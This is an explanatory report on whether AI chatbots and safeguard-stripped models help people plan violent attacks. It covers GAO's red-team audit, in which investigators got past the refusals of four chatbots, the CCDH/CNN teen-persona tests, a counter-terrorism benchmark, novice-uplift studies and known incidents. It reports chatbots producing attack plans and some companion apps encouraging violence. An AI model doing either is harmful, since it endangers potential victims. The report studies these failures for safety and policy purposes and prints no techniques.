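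The technology consultant Brinsa (2026) describes more of the procedure in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*. The investigators opened individual accounts under invented identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started on free plans and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. GAO had decided beforehand to end each test once the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

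Each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours, well short of that limit, although GAO cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. All four suggested a method of attack and specific places to carry it out, and the two chatbots in the bomb scenario also gave an exact date and time. In every test, the investigators' requests triggered the safeguards, which the investigators then bypassed.

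GAO, an arm of Congress, ran the tests in the spring, at about the time of the NCITE briefing. Members of Congress learned at the briefing that models with their safeguards removed would answer questions about attacks, and GAO got the same kind of answers from mainstream chatbots.

### How GAO checked the plans

GAO called the plans "viable", and news headlines repeated the word. Under the agency's definition, which Brinsa quotes, information is viable if someone who used it to plan an attack could probably go through with the plan. A viable plan in this sense might still fail because of traffic, weather or the police.

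The checks combined research, surveillance and interviews. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander at a major metropolitan area's fire department. According to Brinsa, they also spoke to a director at an association of electric companies, visited places the chatbots had suggested, and found and photographed some of the suggested materials. They did not build a device. GAO acknowledged that it had not verified every step, partly for safety and partly for lack of time.

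Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reported for the Associated Press that site visits showed one chatbot had put roads in the wrong place and another had not allowed for an obstacle. GAO still judged the information from all four chatbots sufficient to plan and execute an attack. That is plausible, since an attacker who visited the site could notice such errors as easily as the investigators did, though a mistake in technical instructions would be harder for an amateur to see.

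This was much more checking than anyone has reported for the answers at the April briefing, so the better-documented attack plans of 2026 came from chatbots that were supposed to refuse.

To prevent misuse, GAO did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan or what techniques its investigators used. It also redacted specific results and information about the models. Readers can't check the plans themselves, but they know who examined them and what "viable" meant.

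### What the companies replied

GAO interviewed officials from the four companies and printed their letters in the report's appendices.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, conceded that persistent testers can obtain harmful answers from AI models, and wrote that "we take the finding seriously." But it said it could not verify GAO's findings. According to ABC News, GAO shared findings with companies that asked for them, so Anthropic may have wanted more than the agency was willing to give.

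Google replied that it continues to improve Gemini and that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, wrote that it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each new model.

OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings and acknowledged "the work that remains." It also gave the only figures. According to Brinsa, the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, just under 1 percent, did not meet its current policy.

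That seems to conflict with GAO's finding that ChatGPT, like the other three, had produced a viable plan, but a plan may require only a few bad answers. OpenAI also graded the responses one by one, while GAO judged the information as a whole, and a set of answers can be more dangerous than any one of them. If OpenAI's standard allows every answer in such a set, it is too narrow. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product. An independent reviewer would have to read the 325 responses to determine which explanation is right, and GAO has good reasons not to publish them.

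All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO accepted that they would continue to do so but did not change its conclusion. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, told reporters that the companies had assured the agency they were concerned about the issue and researching it. "However, we conclude that, in its current state, this technology can be dangerous," he said.

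GAO's evidence for "current state" is from the spring, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in September. The companies' changes may have worked, but their assurances don't prove it. Repeating the same tests on the new models would show whether they did.

### What the audit did not measure

GAO recorded whether each chatbot eventually produced a plan but did not calculate how often each one refused. Its results would have the same entry for a chatbot that refused two requests before producing a plan as for one that refused a hundred. OpenAI's figure of three in 325 cannot be used as a refusal rate, because an answer can comply with company policy without being a refusal.

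The results also don't support a ranking of the four products. GAO tested each once, in a single scenario, so a difference between two chatbots might come from the subject or from chance. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of 11 news outlets, notes that GAO described the sample as not statistically significant. All four tests produced plans, which shows that bypassing these safeguards was not a rare piece of luck, but not how often another person would succeed.

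GAO also did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search. The agency wrote on its summary page for *Artificial Intelligence* that the information "wasn't new" but that the chatbots had assembled it into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months." This may well be true, but measuring the time saved would have required a second group of people working on the same plans without AI.

It is just as uncertain how an unskilled person would fare. The invented users knew little about AI, but the people playing them were professional investigators who had time set aside and experts to consult about the results. A real beginner might give up after the first few refusals or follow a bad answer without realising it. But someone with more time and stronger motives than a GAO employee might keep trying for more than 12 hours.

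### Chatbots and users who posed as teenagers

CCDH and CNN came closer to measuring how often chatbots help. They ran hundreds of tests on the default free versions of ten products between 5 November and 11 December 2025. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026), an article on a military news site, summarises the design and results.

The testers posed as two teenagers, one in the United States and one in Ireland. In each of 18 scenarios, the supposed teenager first asked questions that suggested mental distress, then asked about places to attack and weapons to use. CCDH counted how often the chatbot gave what the group called actionable assistance.

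| Chatbot | Result in the CCDH and CNN tests, as SOFX reports it |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100 percent of tests |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97 percent |
| DeepSeek | Assisted in 96 percent |
| ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Replika | Assisted in a majority |
| Character.AI | Encouraged violence in several exchanges |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in 54 percent of responses |
| Claude | Refused in 68 percent of responses and actively discouraged violence in 76 percent of tests |

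Mainstream chatbots differ greatly in how often they refuse. A teenager who asked Claude for help would usually have been refused, while one who asked Perplexity would have received help every time. Claude and My AI refused more often than not, but neither did so consistently. GAO's investigators also got past four chatbots, including Claude, so a chatbot that usually refuses one kind of user may still help another.

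Perplexity, Meta AI and DeepSeek assisted more often in these tests than the altered models did in Sokhansanj's experiment, where they complied with 80 percent of requests on average. This does not show that the three chatbots are more dangerous than altered models, because the requests were different. Sokhansanj gave models single requests for things such as criminal instructions. CCDH's testers asked about locations and weapons, and some of those questions would be harmless coming from someone else. To refuse them, a chatbot has to connect the question with what the user wrote earlier.

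Actionable assistance is also a much lower standard than GAO's viable plan. The name of a place or a type of weapon could count, even if the user could have quickly found it online. Meta AI therefore gave some usable help in 97 percent of tests, but most of that help may have been far from a full plan.

Several companies disputed the results or said they had since made changes. OpenAI called the method adversarial and said it was designed to bypass safeguards. That description fits GAO's investigators better than it fits these testers. SOFX describes the testers posing as teenagers who revealed their distress and growing interest in violence. Those signs should have made the danger easier to notice. Meta objected that simulated conversations do not reflect how people really behave. It is right that scripted tests cannot show how many real teenagers ask such questions, but they do show how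 the products responded when asked.

Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI until 2024, told CNN that the companies would have known about all of these problems, but that this "doesn't mean that they've invested in building out protections against them." The differences in their results partly support him. All ten products were tested with the same two personas and scenarios, and Claude's results show that the technology of late 2025 allowed a company to do much better than most of them did.

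The tests also bear on the encouragement that worried Samuel Hunter and the congressional staffers. CCDH called Character.AI "uniquely unsafe" because it urged users to commit violence, in one case against a health insurance executive and in another against a named politician, even though its safeguards had not been removed. None of the other nine chatbots explicitly encouraged violence, although DeepSeek ended one answer about choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

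### How far the contrast holds

The contrast NCITE presented was broadly accurate for a blunt request made once. The four most popular chatbots all resisted GAO's investigators at first, while the abliterated model in NCITE's example gave instructions even when the request stated its purpose outright. The contrast is much weaker as a claim about what a determined person can eventually get. All four chatbots gave way within a day and a half of office hours, and in the CCDH tests a troubled teenager got help from most products with far less effort.

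Walsh said that the chatbots' safeguards had "failed", but according to the written report, they triggered and the investigators then circumvented them. The Stochastic Parrot found that news outlets differed over which of these accounts to emphasise. Walsh is right if the purpose of a safeguard is to keep an attack plan from reaching the user. But a safeguard that triggers still slows the user down and gives the provider a reason to look at the account, neither of which happens with a stripped model on a private computer.

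In GAO's tests, one company suspended the investigators' covert account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after, though GAO could not tell whether safeguards or an error had caused the deletions. In all three cases the investigators already had their plan, and a company cannot take back an answer that someone has read or copied.

A late response can still be useful, because an attack takes preparation. A user who loses an account can't return to the conversation to correct a mistake or ask about the next step, and has to open another account or switch services to get more help. The provider also has a record of the conversation and some information about the customer, especially one who has paid. Even if the user already has a plan, the provider could help prevent the attack by reporting them to the police before it happens.

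Monitoring lets a provider intervene if it notices the danger and acts quickly enough, but this does not always happen. Finnish court records cited by CCDH show that a 16-year-old used ChatGPT for nearly four months to research a stabbing before he injured three classmates in May 2025. The conversations took place on OpenAI's service, so the company could in principle have noticed them.

The provider can also fix a chatbot for all its users. After the CCDH tests, Google said it had added stricter filters to Gemini for content involving minors and violence. Character.AI introduced a system of safety strikes and restricted access for users under 18. The four companies in GAO's audit could make similar changes based on its findings, so a method that worked on their chatbots in the spring may no longer work.

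The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who want help with violence have no reason to download it. Any copy of the abliterated model from NCITE's comparison that someone saved in April will still answer the same request.

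## Would the answers help someone carry out an attack?

An answer from a model with its safeguards removed helps an attacker only if it is correct, goes beyond what the attacker could easily have found, and describes something the attacker can do. Members of Congress saw in April that these models would answer, and when a reply is quick and fluent, it is easy to assume that it also meets these three conditions.

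Whether an answer would help someone carry out an attack depends on four things: whether the model complied (answered instead of refusing), whether the answer was accurate, whether it provided uplift (help beyond what a person could find in public sources in a similar amount of time), and whether the user could act on it. A correct summary of an encyclopedia article is compliant and accurate but provides no uplift. An original and correct laboratory protocol also provides uplift, but it may be useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

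Most tests of AI models and violence measure compliance, and even GAO's more thorough audit did not measure uplift.

### Why a nuclear bomb is a poor test

Gabe Evans's example from the briefing, "How do I make a nuclear bomb?", is the most frightening question on record, but an answer to it would perhaps help an attacker least. The basic physics has been public for decades, and even a perfect description would not supply the nuclear material a bomb needs. Producing that material takes large industrial plants, and governments guard it closely.

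Lack of information is not the main obstacle to the simplest attacks either, because almost nobody needs instructions to use a knife or a car as a weapon. Uplift should matter most between these extremes, when a person could get the materials but would probably make mistakes with them. Homemade bombs are in this middle range and are common. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Washington think tank CSIS, says that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

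A model that describes a nuclear weapon may be less dangerous than one that can correct a beginner's mistakes with a much cruder weapon. Finding out which models can do this requires testing the content of their answers.

### A benchmark for terrorist requests

Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published the pilot of such a test on 1 July 2026. Its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark covered 27 models, including 23 that were open-weight and two that had their safeguards removed. The researchers graded nearly 2,500 responses to requests about 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse that the organisation had listed.

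Every request was a single question in English. The researchers asked no follow-up questions and did not try again after a refusal. They wrote each request as if it came from a user who wanted to cause harm, was a researcher, or mentioned no particular aim.

Software ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could have found in a comparable time. To measure uplift, the graders then judged how much the model's response added to these results. Few other tests of AI and terrorism include such a comparison, and it makes the pilot more relevant to the briefing than a count of refusals would be.

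| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Full refusals, all models | 57% |
| Refusal or warning followed by the requested content, all models | 15% |
| Responses that gave uplift over a web search, all models | About a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user called the same request research | 42% |
| Compliance by the two stripped models | 89% and 100% |

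Most of these figures come from Tech Against Terrorism's press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) gives a more exact figure for the share with uplift, 32 percent.

Out of every 100 responses, 57 were full refusals and about 32 gave uplift. If none of the full refusals gave uplift, about 11 of the other 43 responses, or a quarter, gave the user at least part of an answer but only information that a web search would have found. A compliance rate would therefore have overstated the help these models gave.

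A refusal rate can also overstate how often a model withholds content. Fifteen responses in 100 opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content. Someone who judged responses by their first sentence might have counted those as refusals too, and reported a rate of 72 percent.

Compliance was about two and a half times as high when the stated purpose was research as when it was harm, although the technical content of the request was the same. But some people who say they are researchers are telling the truth, and a model that refused all of them would be less useful to people who study and prevent attacks.

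Some reports have misstated these numbers. DW presents the 42 percent as a rise from 32 percent, but one figure measures compliance and the other measures uplift. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from ICCT, a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, reports that a third of the models gave helpful responses, but the finding was that a third of the responses were helpful. The share of models that helped at least once was higher. According to Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, 15 of the 27 produced at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond public sources.

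The two stripped models had little effect on the overall result. Of every 100 responses, 43 weren't full refusals. If each of the 27 models received the same number of requests, the stripped pair supplied about seven of those 43. Even if all seven gave uplift, the other 25 models would still have given it in about 27 percent of their responses. Most of the uplift the pilot measured therefore came from models that had not been stripped.

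The published figures of 89 and 100 percent for the stripped models measure only how often they complied. A small model may respond to every request and answer many of them incorrectly. Tech Against Terrorism warns that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating", because the seriousness of the help matters more than how often a model declines, and the same caution applies to a compliance rate.

### How far to trust the grades

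Tech Against Terrorism did not say in its press release whether terrorism specialists, other staff or an AI model graded the responses. It also gave no measure of how often two graders would agree. Uplift is much harder to judge than compliance, so a check on a sample of grades, like Sokhansanj's, would be especially useful here.

The comparison with web searches could also make a model's answer seem to add more than it did, either because the software searched badly or because the model invented a detail that no search could find. Hadley says that graders have to check accuracy when a request involves chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, and that nine models gave technically accurate instructions that a user could follow. If those judgments are right, they are the pilot's most serious finding. It is less clear whether anyone checked accuracy on other subjects, such as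 how to avoid the police.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a "deliberately conservative floor" because real users can ask again or reword a request. That is fair for the compliance figures, but the uplift figure may not be a floor, since a weak search or a generous grader would raise it. The organisation paid for the benchmark itself and offers to help developers use its list of threats in their testing, so it has some interest in showing that existing tests are inadequate.

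Refusal rates also varied by subject, but they did not closely match how useful the answers would be to an attacker. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives and other edged weapons. An answer about knives probably adds less to what an attacker already knows, so the lower refusal rate is less alarming than it sounds.

A larger test followed in October. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Tech Against Terrorism gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests, some of which began "I am a terrorist and I intend to cause mass harm." Three in five models failed, meaning they gave at least one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. This standard doesn't distinguish a model that gave one such answer from one that answered every request,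 though it may be sensible for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

The October test also included the before-and-after comparison that NCITE's example in April may have lacked. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*, a Turkish news agency's account of the CBS story, reports that one of Meta's Llama models scored 97 before someone removed its refusals and about 3 afterwards. (The headline wrongly applies the three-in-five figure only to models with their safeguards removed.) The model is small enough to run on a home computer. The drop is strong evidence that the alteration changed which questions the model would answer, but it does not mean that the alteration added to the information the model contained.

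### Would terrorists want it?

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security researchers at Coventry University, published a skeptical assessment in May 2026, before the pilot's results came out. They judged generative AI by what it lets terrorists do, how easily terrorists can use it, and what effect its use has. On the first point, they found that AI makes terrorists more efficient but saw little sign that it gives them new capabilities. AI can produce propaganda faster and help someone research a target, but terrorists could already study a place from a laptop using maps, photographs and official websites.

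For new kinds of weapon, they found many imagined scenarios but little evidence that a chatbot's answer could lead to a working method. They also noted that a tool can seem useful to a terrorist when it isn't, for example when it gives a confident plan that contains a serious mistake.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin base their argument partly on history. Terrorists have usually preferred tools that are cheap, easy to get, reliable and simple to adapt. While presidents and prime ministers warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction or devastating cyberattacks, attackers were using knives and vehicles. Glazzard and colleagues worry that a new round of alarm would draw money and attention away from more likely dangers.

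Hadley replied that he accepts nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists prefer convenient tools, they should prefer a stripped model on a private computer, because it is cheap, simple to use and easy to adapt, and no company can watch the user or withdraw the service. He also thinks the skeptics are wrong to look for a single answer that would enable someone to build a weapon, since a long conversation may help through many small corrections.

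Hadley is persuasive about convenience. Reliability, which the skeptics also listed, is harder to establish. Hadley's example is a stripped model that is as good as the best available and runs on private hardware, but a home computer can't run the best open-weight models. Hadley calls this a logistical problem that will disappear once somebody offers a large stripped model as an online service. That could happen, but its users would give up some of the privacy that Hadley counts among the tool's attractions.

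Both sides expect AI to make existing methods quicker and easier, but they disagree about how much that matters. Byman and Subrahmanian, writing for CSIS, take a position between them. They expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" and no great rise in sophisticated attacks. Many attacks fail because the attacker is frightened, inexperienced or badly organised, and a chatbot can't remove those problems. But lone attackers are already a serious danger in the United States, so even a small improvement in their competence could lead to more deaths.

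Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar judgment about the Islamic State in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*. They think AI makes the worst imaginable attacks more severe but the likely ones only moderately worse, although small gains can add up over time.

Broekaert and Clarke also distinguish explicit knowledge, which a manual can contain, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice. The Islamic State learned to build effective vehicle bombs through trial and error. The quality of the bombs declined towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had been killed, and manuals alone could not replace them. Unlike a manual, a chatbot can respond to a description of what went wrong, so experiments are needed to find out how much tacit knowledge it can supply.

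### What happens when novices use AI

Researchers can't ask volunteers to prepare an attack, so they ask beginners to do harmless work that requires similar skills, and let only some of them use AI. Three large studies published in 2026 did this.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied people working in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used problems that participants could solve at a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) was carried out at the research organisation RAND for the UK AI Security Institute.

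| Study | Participants and task | Result with AI compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks of laboratory work modelling the production of a virus | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% with the internet only |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, eight sets of biology problems, up to 13 hours for the longest | 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet only |
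| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people of varying skill, simulated cyberattacks | On the easiest attack, completion was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants; the differences in completed attacks were generally not statistically significant |

The two biology studies had such different results because their participants did different tasks. On a computer, novices with AI outperformed experts without it on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. In the laboratory, people had to find the right materials, handle equipment they hadn't been taught to use, and keep going for weeks. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the other group but was about as likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often gave wrong recommendations. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

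More than nine in ten people in each group failed, even though Hong and colleagues had made the work easier in some ways than it would be for a criminal. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and unlimited attempts. The researchers also switched off the models' safety classifiers, so those don't explain the poor results.

This is good evidence against a dramatic effect, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without, which is too few to detect a moderate difference. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Their combined estimate is that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

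The experts had expected more. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the laboratory trial, says the results surprised many of them. OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models of early 2025, had beaten 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own fields, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. But a beginner may not know which of those questions to ask. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than novices did with the models' help, which suggests that the novices were holding the models back.

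*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a smaller study, describes a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done such work. It points to the same obstacle, that people untrained in biology often lack skill more than knowledge.

Other results are less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they used AI as when they used only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Writing a plan is only one part of recreating a virus, but novices usually get that part wrong.

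Uplift also seems to have grown as models improved. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies since 2023. Two from 2024 found no significant uplift, while a later trial measured an uplift of 2.53 times for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The comparison is rough because the studies used different tasks and measures.

It is unclear which users gain most. In the cyber study, novices improved most, though the evidence was weak. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete beginners because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. If so, trials with complete novices miss the people a dangerous model would help most.

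Refusals did not stop most participants. In the computer study, 89.6 percent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards. In the cyber study, half of the AI users were refused at least once, and 40 percent of those had to follow up three or more times. A model without safeguards would have saved them the time they spent following up. Whether it would have helped more of them succeed depends on how good its answers were.

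These studies were not designed to test stripped models, and they did not cover the shootings and kidnappings that members of Congress described. They are also becoming dated, since the laboratory trial used the best models of summer 2025. If Epoch AI's estimate for gaming computers still holds, people can now run models at home that score at least as well on standard tests. METR points out that thorough studies of this kind often don't fit companies' schedules for releasing new models.

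Some developers instead run quicker trials that produce weaker evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes an experiment in which novices used either Reflection's new model or Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The report acknowledges that the sample was small and included an extreme result, and that the findings were not statistically significant. It nevertheless concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The experiment can't support that conclusion because it only compared the two models with each other and had no group of novices working without AI.

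### Encouragement

A chatbot can also do harm without telling the user anything new, since encouragement may affect whether a person tries to carry out an attack. The model that told a congressional staffer in September to go ahead with an attack gave no technical help in that reply. A test of uplift, which measures how much a model adds to what a person is able to do, would not have flagged it.

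Hadley told DW that having "a bomb-making coach" is quite different from finding a bomb-making manual. Byman and Subrahmanian describe how a chatbot could partly replace a recruiter or mentor by agreeing with a person's grievances, reducing their doubts and keeping the conversation going for months. They add that most isolated people never become terrorists, and that exposure to extremist material rarely leads to violence by itself.

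Emily Klein of Moonshot, a US-based organisation that works against online threats and is unrelated to Moonshot AI, made a similar point to DW. Klein thinks chatbots can move a person towards violence faster by flattering their existing beliefs, but said "there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causally creating more terrorists."

There is firmer evidence that some chatbots encourage violence. In the tests by CCDH and CNN, Character.AI did so in seven cases without being asked, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The ten products gave just over 700 responses in total, so if each gave about the same number, Character.AI encouraged violence in roughly one in ten of its responses.

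In the same tests, one chatbot instead connected a user's questions about revenge, school stabbings and knives, and refused to continue. Its reply, which Gizmodo reprinted, said it had "serious concerns about your intentions" and listed places to get help. A model that simply goes along with the plan would not raise those concerns or direct the user to help.

How people respond to encouragement is much less certain, but the cyber study provides a little evidence. Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each simulated attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. If so, AI's help and its encouragement are hard to separate, because early success is itself encouraging. The laboratory trial gives this idea less support, because its two groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort,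 although more people in the AI group started each task. Participants in both studies were doing assigned work and had no moral reason to stop.

Researchers have begun to test for this harm directly. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the 2019 murder of 51 Muslim worshippers in New Zealand, has examined how 11 chatbots respond to users at risk of radicalisation. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, from the foundation's partner Digital Public Square, describes the method. AI simulates whole conversations, including some that glorify past attacks, and the benchmark assesses how the chatbot behaves in them. Running the same conversations with an open-weight model before and after someone removes its safeguards would show whether a model that has lost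 its refusals is also more likely to encourage its user towards violence.

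## Have attackers used AI, and models without safeguards in particular?

Attackers have used AI to prepare for violence in more than 30 publicly known cases. Where public accounts identify the tool, it is nearly always an ordinary chatbot, most often ChatGPT. The public evidence that extremists use models with their safeguards removed is much weaker, and the most specific piece is one person's unverified claim in a chat room. The House Homeland Security Committee's statement that extremists are "increasingly turning to" such models could still be true, because such use is the hardest to detect.

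### What the incident tracker counts

The figure of 30 comes from a tracker of incidents that Tech Against Terrorism keeps alongside its benchmark. By July 2026, the tracker listed more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths.

A case counts if AI acted as an "operational assistant", which presumably excludes people who used it only to make propaganda. Hadley's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) describes the cases as real plots or attacks, so a plot counts even if no attack took place. The organisation's press release includes mass violence as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so attackers without a political aim count too.

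A linked death is any death in one of these cases, even if AI did not cause it and it would have happened without a chatbot. For example, the man responsible for the explosion outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT in his preparations, but he shot himself before the device in his vehicle went off. If the tracker includes his death, it counts as linked to AI.

The total also depends heavily on whether a few cases are included. Swindle's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created 'New Era of Terrorism,' Study Reveals* summarises a 117-page study by the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), which monitors jihadist groups. The study includes the attack that killed 14 people in New Orleans on the same day, because the attacker used Meta smart glasses with AI features. That does not show that he ever asked a language model anything. It also includes a California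 wildfire that killed 12 people, which the accused arsonist allegedly planned with ChatGPT. Adding or removing those two cases would change a total of 70 by more than a third.

Neither the press release nor Hadley's article lists the cases or says how many involved models with their safeguards removed. The tracker therefore supports the claim that attackers use AI, but not the committee's narrower claim about which AI they use.

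Other researchers agree that operational use is growing. In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) used their own database of plots and attacks to show that plotters used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, to create images of a planned attack, and to refine their plans in conversation. They wrote that plotters were turning to "freely available AI products". Small Wars Journal (2026), which republished their article, described these products as commercial language models.

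Some of the increase would have happened even if AI were no use to attackers. David Wells, a former head of research at the UN's counterterrorism directorate, pointed out in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025) that some AI companies already had hundreds of millions of users, many of them young. As more people use chatbots in daily life, more of the people police arrest will have used one. Wells warned that investigators would have to distinguish real innovation from this everyday use.

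### What the known cases show

Six of the better-known cases come from Wells, from MEMRI's study and from reporting on the Florida State University shooting.

| Case | Tool | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, England, December 2021 | Replika, a companion app | Jaswant Singh Chail discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT | Preparing the vehicle explosion |
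| Israel, March 2025 | ChatGPT | A teenager consulted it before trying to stab a border policeman |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | ChatGPT | The suspected gunman allegedly discussed plans for a campus attack |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | ChatGPT | A 16-year-old prepared a school stabbing and drafted a manifesto |
| New York, June 2025 | Not named | A man accused of throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks said AI had helped him make it |

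Both named tools, ChatGPT and Replika, are ordinary commercial products. The New York suspect said only that he had "used AI", which could mean anything from a popular chatbot to a model on his own computer.

These accounts contain much more detail about what the attackers wanted than about what the chatbots answered. Someone who consults ChatGPT about an attack may get a refusal, some harmless general facts or real help, and short reports of the Las Vegas and Israeli cases do not show which of these the attackers received. GAO's audit found that the same conversation can contain refusals and, eventually, a plan, so even a record of one refusal would not show that the chatbot gave no help.

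The Windsor Castle case is the exception, because the chatbot's replies are public. Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he had created and regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the queen, it answered "that's very wise", and it also told him he would succeed. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him on the castle grounds on Christmas Day.

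This is a real example of the encouragement that Samuel Hunter fears from abliterated models, and it came from a commercial app almost a year before ChatGPT was released. It doesn't prove that the app caused the attempt, since Chail raised the idea himself and nobody can know whether objections would have stopped him. But the app's replies encouraged him at a point when a friend might have called the police.

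Wells examined the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York cases and concluded that none of the publicly available cases showed AI providing a capability that would have been difficult to get in other ways. He also doubted that at least two of the three incidents were terrorism. His conclusion about capability fits the Pirkkala and Israeli attacks especially well, since both attackers used blades and needed no technical instructions.

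This test is demanding, though, because AI can make an attack more likely without providing anything new, for example by saving an impatient person several weeks of searching. The Finnish attacker returned to ChatGPT over nearly four months, and those conversations may have helped him stay committed to the plan even if every fact in them was available elsewhere. Wells was also writing in September 2025, before much of the evidence about organised groups appeared.

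### The Florida investigation

The Florida State University case has had the largest legal consequences for an AI company. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, expanded a state investigation of OpenAI to cover possible criminal charges in the week of the April briefing, according to the Politico article that the House Homeland Security Committee reprinted. WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) reports that the state filed a case against the company on 1 June.

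A survivor followed in August with a federal lawsuit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, alleging that ChatGPT helped plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). On 28 September, Uthmeier asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added more safety measures. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) described the requested halt as temporary.

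These are allegations, and the number of legal filings does not make them stronger evidence of what ChatGPT did. The conversation could show what the suspect asked and how the chatbot replied, but not what he would have done without the chatbot, which matters most for judging AI's contribution to the deaths.

### Organised groups

A study published in July 2026 examined AI use by an armed organisation rather than a lone attacker. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees said that both its main factions had used AI before, during and after operations.

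The former members named six tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. All are mainstream chatbots, although some of the companies behind them also publish open-weight models. Interviewees described specialist units that managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, put commanders' questions to the chatbots and passed on the answers. Most lower-ranking fighters could not use the tools themselves. Foreign jihadist operatives ran training sessions between 2023 and 2025, and about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one of them.

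The chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attacks. The former members called these refusals manageable, because trained users could get around them or ask their outside contacts for help. If a company blocked an account, they moved to another one. GAO's investigators found something similar in their tests, but here the users were members of a terrorist organisation.

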